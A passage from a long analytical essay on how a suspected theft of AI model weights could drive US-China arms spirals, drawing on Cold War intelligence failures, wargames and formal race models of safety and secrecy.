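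Americans had learned from the missile gap to trust satellite photographs, but these were much less useful here because a weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine plant from above. Investigators needed an insider, as they probably would to find a stolen model in a government data center. The effects of the underestimate are hard to trace because the Soviet Union never used the weapons in a war. Western countries presumably had less reason to prepare medical defenses, and they couldn't press Moscow about facilities they didn't know existed.

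### Successes that attract less attention

These are famous failures, so they don't show how often intelligence agencies are wrong or whether they overestimate more often than they underestimate. Good estimates rarely lead to an inquiry or get a name. Few people remember that the analysts who sharply cut their ICBM figure in September 1961 also found strong support for their earlier estimate of 250–300 medium-range launchers, most of them within range of Europe. The commission on Iraq likewise praised the discovery of Libya's nuclear program, which Muammar Gaddafi then gave up.

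The known failures may also not be representative of all failures. The occupation of Iraq allowed investigators to show that the country had no stockpiles, but most overestimates never get such a thorough check. Some underestimates come to light through a war, an accident or a defector, while others may remain secret. If Pasechnik had not defected, suspicions about the Soviet biological program might have seemed exaggerated for years.

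These cases show that secrecy can lead to errors in either direction. Analysts fill gaps in the evidence with assumptions, often based on the last surprise. They overestimated Soviet missiles after Sputnik and Iraq's weapons programs after 1991, but underestimated Iraq's nuclear program in the 1980s, partly because they assumed it would use modern methods. A government that has just discovered one stolen AI model would probably be too quick to suspect another theft, while one embarrassed by its own false accusation might not be suspicious enough.

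### Counting missiles and looking for a copied file

The missile gap ended because ICBMs need launch sites, roads and supporting buildings, which satellites could photograph. In June 1961 the CIA thought that 50–100 launchers would probably mean 10–15 site complexes. If satellites had an independent 50% chance of revealing each complex, they would miss all of ten complexes about once in 1,000 times. The theft of a single AI model, with the same chance of detection, would go unnoticed half the time. Moderate coverage can therefore rule out a large missile force but leaves considerable doubt about a single theft.

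A missile count also remains useful for a while because building another site takes many months, whereas a thief can copy a file again as soon as someone finds or destroys the first copy.

None of these estimates depended on whether the rival had stolen the estimator's own weapon. The Soviet Union copied the American B-29 bomber in the 1940s, but the bomber gap was about newer aircraft of Soviet design. American analysts knew that the Soviet ICBM existed and had to estimate how many there were. After a suspected theft, the victim can test the weapon itself but has to estimate whether the rival has it at all. Being able to test the weapon makes some of the Cold War's wilder guesses about performance less likely. But because the rival either has the weapon or doesn't, there may be no intermediate number on which the agencies could gradually converge.

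## How suspicion can turn into an arms spiral

A government that can't settle whether a rival has its model will probably take precautions anyway, and the rival will notice some of them. Suppose American analysts put the chance of theft at 11 percent, as in the earlier example, but China has in fact stolen nothing. Events could then unfold like this:

1. American planners begin preparing for a China that is half a month behind instead of six months.
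2. Washington urges its companies to finish their next models sooner and to say less about their work.
3. Chinese analysts see the Americans speeding up and can learn less about what they are building. Because China has no copy, theft may not occur to them as the reason. They may conclude that Washington wants a decisive lead.
4. China gives its best laboratory more chips and closes it to outsiders.
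5. American analysts see a Chinese project that has suddenly become larger and more secretive, and think China has something to hide.

Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* defines a spiral as any conflict process that reinforces itself. One starts here when the Americans treat China's response to their precautions as evidence of theft. Suppose that, faced with those precautions, China would speed up and hide its work 80 percent of the time if it had stolen a model and 60 percent of the time if it had not. Analysts who see this behavior should raise their estimate of the chance of theft from 11 to 14 percent. But analysts can overlook their own side's effect on a rival, as Garthoff saw in the Cold War. If they forget about the American precautions, they may think an innocent China would behave this way only 20 percent of the time, and their estimate will jump to 33 percent.

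*Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) separates three kinds of imperfect information that can lead to conflict. Mistrust is uncertainty about what an adversary wants or can do, misperception is an imperfect view of its actions, and misunderstanding is uncertainty about what each side believes about the other's beliefs. All three appear in the example. The Americans don't know what China has, they see only part of what it does, and they don't realize that China has no idea why they are alarmed.

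### Frightened rivals and aggressive ones

*The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a handout from an MIT OpenCourseWare course on American foreign policy, summarizes two ways that states can misjudge each other, which Jervis described in a 1976 book. In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes a rival and expects better behavior, but the rival becomes frightened or angry and more willing to use force. The first state decides that it was too mild and punishes harder. Even states with only minor differences can end up at war. Under this model, conciliation is therefore the better policy.

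In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions and expects restraint. The rival thinks its threats have worked and demands more. When the conceding state finally stands firm, the rival may not believe it and may go too far. Under this model, a state does better to be firm from the start.

Each policy can therefore do harm if used on the wrong kind of rival. If China had stolen a model to see what it could get away with, a mild American response might encourage it to steal the next one. If China had stolen nothing and feared American dominance, sanctions would confirm its fear.

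Proof of a theft would not fully settle how to respond. A state may steal a model because it wants to dominate its rival or because it fears falling behind. Punishing a frightened thief could start a spiral, but letting the theft go unpunished might teach it that stealing works.

According to the handout, firmness is safest against a state that knows it is the aggressor. Concessions to a strong state are also riskier, because it is more likely to think its threats produced them. Some concessions also increase the rival's power to make further demands. Selling China more advanced chips would do this, since China could use them to train models or run a stolen one. Explaining the purpose of a new security measure would give away much less.

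Governments find it hard to see how frightening they look. Jervis recounts that at a 1949 Senate hearing on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the treaty was aimed only at armed aggression. Acheson added that any nation claiming to be its target should remember the Biblical line "The guilty flee when no man pursueth". By this reasoning, a Soviet objection would have been proof of Soviet aggression. American officials could reason the same way about China if it complained that new security rules at AI laboratories were directed against it.

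Planners may also overlook the option of restraint. A 1903 British army memo compared three outcomes of a railway rivalry with Russia near the Persian-Afghan border: only Britain builds, only Russia builds, or both build. Jervis points out that the memo never mentioned the possibility that neither would build, which biased the analysis toward building. An AI planning paper that compared "we speed up" with "only they speed up" would have the same flaw.

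But understanding the security dilemma can also mislead a government. Jervis thinks the British were so aware of how misunderstandings had contributed to the First World War that they treated Hitler as a leader with limited grievances. France worried more about security in the 1920s and may have made relations with Germany worse than necessary. A government that suspects theft risks both underestimating a hostile rival and needlessly antagonizing one, and the evidence about the theft may be little help in judging which risk is greater.

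### A reaction model

Suppose each state puts one unit of effort into AI whatever its rival does, and adds 0.6 units for every unit of effort it believes the rival is making. Effort could mean money, chips or engineers. If the state overestimates the rival's effort by a share *b*, its own effort is

*x* = 1 + 0.6(1 + *b*)*y*,

where *y* is the rival's true effort. The rival follows the same rule. This is a simplified version of the arms-race equations that Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician, worked out in the 1930s.

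Both states start with an effort of 1 and adjust at the same time. If neither overestimates the other (*b* = 0), both rise to 1.6 in the first round and 1.96 in the second. The increases keep shrinking, and effort settles at 2.5. More generally, it settles at 1 / [1 − 0.6(1 + *b*)], as long as 0.6(1 + *b*) is less than 1.

| Overestimate (*b*) | After 1 round | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds | Long run |
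|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.3 | 12.2 | 25.8 | No limit |

An overestimate of 30 percent raises the final effort by about 80 percent, because each state reacts to an exaggerated picture of the other's reaction. Once the overestimate reaches two-thirds, each unit of effort provokes at least one unit in reply, and the race never levels off. After the first round, though, effort is similar in the 30 percent and 70 percent cases (1.8 and 2.0), so observers would have trouble telling early on whether a race would level off.

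The endless race depends on several assumptions, including that both states overestimate each other. If Washington overestimates Beijing by 70 percent and Beijing judges Washington correctly, American effort settles at 5.2 and Chinese effort at 4.1. An unfounded American suspicion would then raise China's effort by about two-thirds, but the race would still level off.

A spiral also requires the error to grow with the rival's effort. If each state instead overestimated the other's effort by one unit, regardless of its true level, both would settle at 4. A suspected theft could lead to either kind of error. American analysts might treat a single stolen model as a fixed addition to China's strength, or they might raise their estimate by a percentage, because a better model would make every Chinese chip more useful.

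The equation also assumes that *b* stays the same. Better intelligence could reduce it, while mistaking China's reactions for signs of guilt could increase it. A small chance of theft moves a cautious estimate much more than an average one, so a government that responds to the cautious estimate will behave as if *b* were much larger.

Finally, real governments have limited chips, electricity and money, and other uses for them. Jervis notes that governments with pressing needs at home give up more when they arm, which weakens the security dilemma. A real race would therefore stop at some point even if the equation had no limit, though it might be at a level both sides regretted.

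### Why suspected theft is hard to calm

A state falsely accused of theft has a harder time conciliating its accuser than the spiral model suggests. Two states in a naval race can agree to build fewer ships, but an innocent state has no stolen copy to give up, so it can't offer the concession its accuser most wants. Inspections of its known data centers would not prove its innocence either.

Punishing a rival on suspicion can also weaken its reasons not to steal. Suppose China expects a 60 percent chance of losing access to American chips if it steals a model, and a 50 percent chance of losing that access over a false accusation if it doesn't. Stealing then adds only ten percentage points to the risk, and China might decide that the model is worth it.

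The Americans could try to settle the question by breaking into Chinese government networks to look for a copy. This creates what Ben Buchanan calls the cybersecurity dilemma in his 2017 book of that name. A state may enter another's networks only to learn about threats to itself, but the access could also help it attack later, and the state that discovers the intruder can't easily tell the intruder's purpose. If China found American hackers in the network that ran its military AI, it might reasonably fear sabotage, even if the hackers were only looking for stolen weights.

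In *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, the technologist Eric Drexler describes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that went unnoticed in critical American infrastructure for years until 2023. He says it gave China both information and the ability to attack. He also says one of the main uncertainties in an AI race is what a rival may have acquired through espionage, and warns that one side's reasonable hedging can look like aggression to the other.

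A state that has stolen a model may rush to use it if it fears discovery, because the copy is going out of date and exposure could bring sanctions or sabotage. It might search for software flaws or train its own models, and keep spare copies in several places. An innocent state that fears unfair sanctions might stockpile chips before the sanctions begin. Analysts in Washington could mistake this for preparation to run a stolen model on a large scale.

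### Attacks based on suspicion

A government might also use sabotage or force against a suspected thief. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) study a state considering a military investment large enough to shift the balance of power. They show that if its rival can see the investment perfectly, the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it, and peace prevails. If the rival can't see it, the state may be tempted to arm in secret and present the result as an accomplished fact. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, much as the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist.

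Stealing a model resembles a secret investment, because the victim may learn of it only after the thief has the copy. But a government that attacked on suspicion would often attack a country that had stolen nothing. If its estimates were accurate and it attacked whenever it saw an 11 percent chance of theft, 89 of every 100 attacks would hit a rival that had no copy. Even if the rival had stolen the model, destroying one data center might leave other copies untouched. To keep the thief from using the model, an attacker would have to destroy a large share of the thief's chips, which would be a much bigger act of war.

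The temptation to attack depends on how quickly a stolen model would help. Pruet and colleagues imagine a country that is permanently behind in AI and can either wait or try to cripple the leader's program. If AI's benefits arrive gradually, the lagging country has little reason to attack, since it would suffer from the fighting and lose nothing vital by waiting. If they arrive abruptly and give the leader a decisive advantage, an attack becomes more attractive. They add that a country is less likely to strike first if it believes there is time to respond.

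Suspicion of theft can give both countries a reason to strike. The country that suspects theft may fear that a copy of its model will soon give its rival a sudden jump in capability. The rival, guilty or not, may see that country speeding up and fear being left permanently behind. In either case, the danger is smaller if officials expect the new capability to take months or years to have an effect.

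In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could have a calming effect. Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. They compare the present situation to nuclear deterrence and call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. In their view, no major power will let another build an AI that could dominate it or escape control. Each should expect its rivals to disable such a project before it is finished, so none should attempt one.

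This kind of deterrence depends on what states can see of each other's AI projects. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect sabotage if any rival believes its project poses an unacceptable risk, so a mistaken belief can lead to an attack. They want states to use espionage and inspections to tell dangerous projects from ordinary commercial ones, and acknowledge that rumors alone can cause fear. Yet a state that suspects theft will probably make its laboratories more secretive. This may prevent further theft, but it also makes it harder for rivals to judge what the laboratories are doing and more likely that they will assume the worst.

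Theft also complicates MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues rank hostile acts from espionage up to attacks on data centers, and they class stealing weights with covert sabotage, a step above ordinary spying. A government that accepted this ranking might respond to a suspected theft as if it had suffered sabotage. The researchers also note that training an AI model is unpredictable enough to hide some sabotage. So a company whose new model disappoints may wrongly suspect sabotage, just as its government may wrongly suspect theft.

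MAIM is also designed to stop large projects, which need enormous data centers that a rival can find and disrupt. A stolen copy that runs on a few dozen chips is a much smaller target. The threat of sabotage might discourage a thief from building a successor to the model, but would do little to stop the thief from using the copy for hacking.

### What games and scenarios can show

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about the race to build very powerful AI. Four teams usually play the US and Chinese governments and two technology companies. They choose their actions without knowing the others' choices and can keep some actions secret. A facilitator then decides the results, often by rolling dice. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

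Theft of model weights or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games. Late in a game, one alliance often led in AI while the other led in hacking, so the weaker AI developers could steal what they lacked. This often made the situation less stable. Some thefts led to rapid escalation, but others led to negotiations or drew no reaction from any team.

In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing its most powerful AI. Pruet and colleagues describe this danger in their case of abrupt progress. Teams rarely agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, and when they did, they often broke the agreements in secret.

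Gruetzemacher and colleagues also observed that building up military forces could be less destabilizing than building up hacking power. They suggest this may be because players could not hide a military buildup but could develop hacking power in private. If they are right, rivals find hidden strength more alarming than visible strength. But hacking power was often decisive late in the game, and players seemed to feel less bound by norms when using it, so secrecy may not be the main reason.

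These games are weak evidence about how governments would behave. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of many actions and are among the paper's authors. They filled in a written record for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players worked in AI or were training to do so, and the teams had victory conditions that encouraged them to compete. The paper also doesn't compare games in which a team knew of a theft with games in which it only suspected one. The games do show that people who know the subject readily turn to theft and escalation when the rules allow it, and that a theft can lead to talks as well as attacks.

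*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes one theft in more detail. In early 2027, China steals the weights of a leading American company's best model. The company detects the theft and informs the White House, which brings military and intelligence staff into the company's security team. The president authorizes cyberattacks on the main Chinese AI company, but they do little damage because China has already moved much of its computing to a heavily protected site. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan, and the Chinese company hurries to use the stolen model in its own research.

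The scenario contains almost every part of the spiral: tighter security, an attempt at sabotage, military signals and a thief in a hurry. But the Americans in it know about the theft, so it is about retaliation more than suspicion. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites the scenario to illustrate that leaked weights can eliminate safety advantages and that a faster race leaves less time for diplomacy. A scenario can make such a chain of events easier to understand and draw attention to decisions that might break it. It can't show how likely the chain is, because its writers choose every step; here, they could have had the president call Beijing instead of ordering a cyberattack.

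### Would the race happen anyway?

Companies might build AI just as fast if nobody suspected theft. They want profits and prestige, and they compete with one another as well as with foreign rivals. In the game Intelligence Rising, the technology companies almost always raced even when all research was public. The victory conditions encouraged racing, but players didn't need secrecy or suspicion to start.

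Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues that talk of an AI race persists because it is useful to technology companies, which prefer to avoid regulation, and to politicians, who like a simple story about a foreign rival. He cites Vice President JD Vance's speech at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, which warned against "excessive regulation" and also said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their militaries. That year, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws told Congress that the United States could lose to China without it, but Congress did not enact the ban.

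Abiri's argument doesn't show that officials are pretending, since a useful fear may also be sincere. It does suggest that some policies that look like reactions to China would have had powerful supporters anyway. Chinese observers can make the opposite mistake and read a company's commercial race as a government plan for domination.

Even the Cold War arms race may not have been a pure spiral. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, the historian Francis Gavin recalls being surprised that Jervis did not think the security dilemma had caused the Cold War. If the Soviet Union and the United States had real conflicts of interest, better information would not have removed them, and the same could be true of the United States and China.

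In the reaction model, this argument implies that 0.6 is far too high. Suppose each state adds only 0.1 units of effort for every unit it sees in its rival. Even if both overestimate the other's effort by 70 percent, each state's effort rises only about 8 percent, from 1.11 to 1.20 units. Suspicion would hardly matter, and almost all of the effort would come from motives unrelated to the rival. Nobody has measured the real figure, and it may well differ between companies and governments.

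Companies already have strong commercial reasons to move fast, so a suspected theft may not speed them up much. But the suspicion gives governments reasons to take steps that the market doesn't reward, such as closing laboratories to foreigners, breaking into a rival's networks and blocking chip exports. Some of these steps cost companies money, and leading AI firms have lobbied against export restrictions. Profit can therefore explain much of the speed of AI development, but it is a poor explanation for precautions that companies oppose.

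## What formal models say about secrecy in technology races

States in a technology race choose how careful to be as well as how much effort to make. A state that skips safety tests may finish a powerful AI sooner, but the AI is then more likely to cause a disaster that harms everyone. Game theorists have used this tradeoff to work out whether such a disaster becomes more likely when the rivals know each other's strength. These race models leave out war, which appears only in a separate group of models about arming and bargaining.

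### A race that the better team always wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. With two teams, the rules are:

- Each team has a capability *x*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- Precautions slow a team down, so its performance is *x* − *s*. The team with the higher performance wins.
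- The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if the other team's AI works. The number η is enmity. At η = 0.9, a rival's success is worth only 0.1, hardly better than a disaster.

On this scale, a capability lead of 0.45 gives a team slightly less than half the advantage it could gain by dropping every precaution.

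The teams' choices depend on what they know. If nobody knows even their own capability, both teams choose the same safety level, μ/(2η). If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses *x*/(1 + η), so stronger teams are more careful. If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety is the gap between the two capabilities divided by η. (Safety can never exceed 1 in any of these cases.)

The rule for public knowledge follows from the laggard's options. Suppose the leader is ahead by a gap Δ and chooses safety *s*. The laggard can narrowly win by lowering its own safety to *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth *s* − Δ, while losing is worth (1 − η)*s*, so the laggard will undercut the leader unless *s* is at most Δ/η. The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/η, which means it takes more risk when its lead is smaller.

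With η = 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and μ = 2, these strategies give a disaster risk of zero if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, about 30 percent if each team knows only its own, and about 38 percent if capabilities are public. These figures are calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, who do not give this example. The risk when each team knows only its own capability is (1 + η)²/(3μ²), or 3.61/12. The risk when capabilities are public is η/μ − η²/(3μ²), or 0.45 − 0.0675.

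Secrecy is safer here because only weak teams take large risks when capabilities are private, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When capabilities are public, two strong teams that are close in capability also take large risks. In the example, the winner's safety is below one-half about 23 percent of the time when capabilities are private and 40 percent of the time when they are public.

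Even in this model, openness is sometimes safer than secrecy. When enmity is much lower, at 0.3, and capabilities are between 0 and 1, the risk is about 49 percent under private knowledge and 27 percent under public knowledge. Friendly rivals have little reason to fight over a narrow lead, so learning that their capabilities are close does less harm.

### Adding luck to the race

In the Armstrong model, a team that is ahead by a hair wins for certain. Real research is less predictable. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of the model but made the better performer only more likely to win. If two states have performances *k*₁ and *k*₂, where *k* = *x* − *s*, the first wins with probability

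e^(*mk*₁) / [e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)].

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness, or how strongly a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning. At *m* = 0, each side has an even chance of winning. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 60 percent chance of winning at *m* = 4 and 73 percent at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's chance approaches 100 percent and the model becomes the Armstrong model.

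Each state chooses its level of safety to maximize *s*₁*P*₁ + (1 − η)*s*₂*P*₂, where *s*₁ and *P*₁ are its own safety and chance of winning, and *s*₂ and *P*₂ are its rival's. Emery-Xu and colleagues solved the game under the same three assumptions about what states know. Their main result is that public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless decisiveness (*m*) is high. In their illustration, with η = 0.9 and capabilities between 0 and 1.44, private knowledge becomes safer when *m* exceeds 6. If states know nothing about capabilities, even their own, the outcome is always at least as safe as under private knowledge, but real states are unlikely to be that ignorant.

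In the model, information about capabilities can either reduce or increase risk-taking, and decisiveness determines which effect is larger. If states learn that they are far apart, the laggard has little to gain from recklessness and the leader can relax. But states that learn they are close may cut precautions to get in front.

For example, two states that know they are exactly equal each have a 50 percent chance of winning. If one of them raises its safety, *s*, by a tiny amount ε, its AI becomes more likely to work in the half of cases where it wins, which is worth ε/2. But its chance of winning falls by *m*ε/4, and winning instead of losing is worth η*s*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = 2/(*m*η). With η = 0.9, safety is 0.56 at *m* = 4 and 0.22 at *m* = 10. Below about *m* = 2.2, even equal rivals take no risks, because reducing safety raises their chance of winning too little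 to be worthwhile.

The same reasoning gives the chance of disaster for other gaps. The article does not print these figures, but they follow from its equations when η = 0.9 and both states know the gap.

| Gap in capability | *m* = 4 | *m* = 10 | No luck at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44% | 78% | 100% |
| 0.09 | 44% | 77% | 90% |
| 0.45 | 35% | 57% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 18% | 0% |

At *m* = 4, the worst discovery two states can make is that they are level, which puts the risk of disaster at 44 percent. At *m* = 10, the same discovery makes disaster likely. Luck also adds risk, because a careless laggard sometimes wins. A gap of 0.45 is therefore more dangerous at *m* = 10 than in a race without luck, where the more careful leader always wins.

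When each state knows only its own capability, decisiveness has less effect on how much risk it takes than when capabilities are public. A state that cannot see its rival's capability doesn't know when the two are nearly level, which is when a little extra speed matters most. It also doesn't know when its rival is too far behind to win, so it keeps taking some risks in a race where openness would have let both states relax.

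### An error in the published threshold

Emery-Xu and colleagues also give a condition for when public knowledge is more dangerous than secrecy in a race with no luck. The capability range μ must exceed [(η + 1)³ + η²]/(3η), which is 2.84 at η = 0.9, so openness should be safer at μ = 2. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, which should describe the same case, give the opposite result, with a 38 percent risk of disaster under openness and 30 percent under secrecy.

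The cube should probably be a square. It appears in both the journal's text and Emery-Xu and colleagues' August 2023 manuscript, so the typesetters did not introduce it. With a square, the condition agrees with the Armstrong formulas wherever μ is at least 1 + η. But at η = 0.9, the two risks cross at a μ of about 1.44, which is below that range.

This is the value in the article's own illustration. As *m* grows without limit in that example, the risk approaches about 49 percent under both public and private knowledge, so the advantage of secrecy above *m* = 6 fades again in extremely decisive races. The advantage persists if the range of capabilities is wider. The main finding doesn't depend on the printed condition, so the mistake doesn't affect it, but anyone who used the condition to decide whether to publish capabilities could choose wrongly.

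### How decisive is the AI race?

Nobody has measured *m* for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when researchers are still searching for a method that works, and high when a new technology improves on a familiar one. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so it was unclear whether more funding would bring a country closer to having one. By 1942 the range had narrowed, and the United States could forecast the remaining work fairly well. It then spent heavily on the project and went ahead with the first test, although the physicist Edward Teller had worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

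AI has features of both situations. If a model improves predictably with more compute, a lead in chips should fairly reliably produce a better model. But companies also jump ahead by finding new methods, which makes the order of finish harder to predict. Decisiveness may also depend on the prize. A small lead could determine who first finds a flaw in a particular program but not who has the stronger economy ten years later.

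States may also disagree about *m*. The model assumes that both know its value, and Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest dropping this assumption in later work. A state that does not expect a close race might still cut corners if it believes that its rival expects one.

### Do past races fit?

Emery-Xu and colleagues match the model to four historical cases. Sputnik's launch was public and showed the United States that it was close behind the Soviet Union. The United States sped up its satellite program and launched its first satellite four months later. South Africa secretly built its first nuclear weapon by 1979 and five more by 1990 without setting off a race. Most members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty know that they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not try to catch up. During the missile gap, the United States wrongly believed that it was behind and built quickly.

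These cases make the argument easier to grasp, but they test it only loosely. The article counts South Africa as close to a capable leader, though it was far behind both superpowers. Treaty members also have other reasons not to build bombs, including access to civilian nuclear technology and fear of punishment. The American missile buildup rested on a false estimate, whereas states in the model's private case know the true range of possible rivals but can't see which one they face. "Risk" also refers to accidents in the model, but to weapons stockpiles and foreign retaliation in some of the cases.

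### Putting a theft into the model

Neither race model includes theft. Each state keeps the capability it starts with. Emery-Xu and colleagues mention spying as one way that capabilities could become public, but leave to future research the use of spying to gain a rival's knowledge. A thief who steals a model's weights both gains capability and learns exactly what the victim's model can do.

One can still treat a theft as a change in the gap. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.45, with η = 0.9 and no luck in the race. Its safety is 0.45/0.9, or 0.5. A theft cuts the gap to 0.09. If both states know the new gap, the leader's safety falls to 0.09/0.9, or 0.1, and the risk of disaster rises from 50 to 90 percent. Based on the earlier table, the same theft would raise the risk from 35 to 44 percent at *m* = 4, and from 57 to 77 percent at *m* = 10.

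Hidden theft needs an extra assumption about who knows what. Suppose the victim fixes its safety level first, and a thief who knows that level then responds. The results for a race without luck are:

| Situation | Victim's safety | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No theft and no suspicion | 0.5 | Victim | 50% |
| Theft that the victim does not suspect | 0.5 | Thief, with safety just under 0.41 | 59% |
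| Open theft | 0.1 | Victim | 90% |
| No theft, but the victim prepares for one | 0.1 | Victim | 90% |

A victim that doesn't know about the theft acts as if it were well ahead, so the thief can overtake it by dropping only slightly below a safety of 0.41. A disaster is less likely than after open theft, but the victim loses the race and receives a payoff of about 0.04 (0.1 × 0.41).

A government that only suspects a theft can keep its safety at 0.5, which gets it 0.5 if there was no theft and 0.04 if there was, or cut its safety to 0.1, which gets it 0.1 either way. If it weighs these outcomes by their probability, it should keep its safety at 0.5 unless it is at least 87 percent sure of a theft. At the 11 percent probability from the earlier examples, it should not reduce its safety at all.

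A maximin planner would cut safety to 0.1 on any real suspicion, because 0.1 is better than 0.04. A government that plans on the 5th percentile would do the same once the chance of theft passes 5 percent. Worst-case planning can therefore produce the same 90 percent risk of disaster as an open theft, even when nobody has stolen anything. This happens because the planner counts losing the race as the worst case and accepts a very likely disaster to avoid it.

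This example is far too simple to guide a government. A real victim could improve its security or buy more chips instead of skipping tests, and nobody knows how to convert a lag of six months into a gap of 0.45. The victim also can't usually commit to a safety level before the thief moves. If both move at once, the thief can't count on narrowly beating the victim, because the victim may try to do the same.

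Other omissions matter more when states race repeatedly. In the two race models, each state chooses once and the race then ends. A real victim might see its rival speed up, revise its estimate of theft and choose again, as in a spiral. The rival's stolen copy would also go out of date, so the gap might widen again if both sides waited.

The models also usually assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. After a theft, both states may be running much the same powerful AI, and the loser's carelessness could be just as harmful. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's safety count as well, both states became less careful in all three knowledge scenarios, because each gained less of the benefit from its own precautions. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a laggard that is weak, or whose rivalry with the leader is only moderate, will use a risky technology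 only if it catches up with the leader, and theft is one way to do that.

### Why states create uncertainty on purpose

In the race models, the modelers decide what the states know. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, instead let the uncertainty come from the states' own choices. Two states start with no private information. Each invests in its military, then they bargain, and they go to war if bargaining fails. Meirowitz and Sartori show, for a large class of such models, that states have reason to keep each other guessing about their exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

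An invented example shows why being predictable may not benefit a state. State A can arm secretly, which lowers its payoff by 2. State B then either makes a concession, which lowers B's payoff by 3 and raises A's by 5, or stands firm. If B stands firm and A is armed, a war lowers B's payoff by 10 and raises A's by 4. If B stands firm and A is unarmed, neither payoff changes.

If B were sure that A had armed, it would concede, and A could have saved the cost of arming. If B were sure that A had not armed, it would stand firm, and A would do better to arm and fight. B therefore can't remain sure either way. In the stable result, A arms 30 percent of the time and B concedes half the time, which leads to war in 15 percent of cases. These wars happen even though both states judge the odds correctly and would have been better off with a reliable way to avoid the fight.

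Meirowitz and Sartori use their result to explain why states spend so much on secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger. By the same logic, a thief might want its rival to stay unsure whether the thief has a copy, since a rival that knew could adjust. An innocent state might also welcome this doubt if it brought concessions. But their models concern states that choose how much to arm. The argument applies to AI only if uncertainty about a stolen model gives the thief some bargaining power, and a thief that mainly fears sanctions would presumably prefer its rival to be sure that nothing had happened.

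### Watching a rival make progress

*A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models a state developing nuclear weapons over time while a second state watches through imperfect intelligence. The second state prefers not to attack early, because the program may stall. If the two cannot agree on a deal to stop the program, the second state waits until the weapon seems imminent and then attacks.

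In Bas and Coe's model, it is a matter of chance when a nuclear weapons program advances and when the rival state watching it finds out. The program may therefore succeed before the rival expects it to, or the rival may attack a program that was still far from a bomb. Bas and Coe put "mistaken" in quotation marks when they describe such preventive wars, presumably because the attack may have been reasonable given the evidence.

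In Debs and Monteiro's model, by contrast, peace holds when investment is perfectly visible, because the threat of attack deters states from investing. Better but still imperfect intelligence need not have the same effect. Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives* lists improved intelligence and sabotage among the measures that, in the Bas and Coe model, may discourage one country from building a bomb but encourage another to build one.

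Bas and Coe prove that once the second state's nuclear program succeeds, there will be no war, preventive or otherwise. The first state will demand a smaller share of whatever they are disputing than it did before, equal to what it would expect from a war with a nuclear-armed rival plus the damage that war would do to the rival. If the first state could expect 30 percent from fighting, and the damage to its rival would be worth 20 percent, it would demand half and the rival would accept.

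This formal model fits a suspected theft of AI weights badly because there may be no period in which the theft looks imminent. A nuclear program takes years and passes through stages that a rival may detect, whereas copying the file immediately gives a thief the complete model. The waiting strategy suits the slower work that follows a theft, such as building a large cluster to train a successor.

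The peaceful ending also depends on the first state knowing that its rival has the weapon, so that it can make the right demand. If a victim of AI model theft doubted that the theft had happened, it might demand as much as before, and a thief with more power than the victim realized might refuse. Even if the theft were known, the analogy would be imperfect, because a stolen model may not deter an attack the way a nuclear weapon does.

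### Models from 2026

Most recent models of AI races either leave out uncertainty or apply it to something other than rivals' capabilities. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. A country's security is its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's capability, where ψ measures the rivalry. One more unit of a country's own capability therefore adds one unit of security, whether its rival is far behind or level. A theft would make the victim less secure but give it no new reason to speed up, whether or not it knew about the theft. This result follows from the formula's simplicity and is not a finding about real states.

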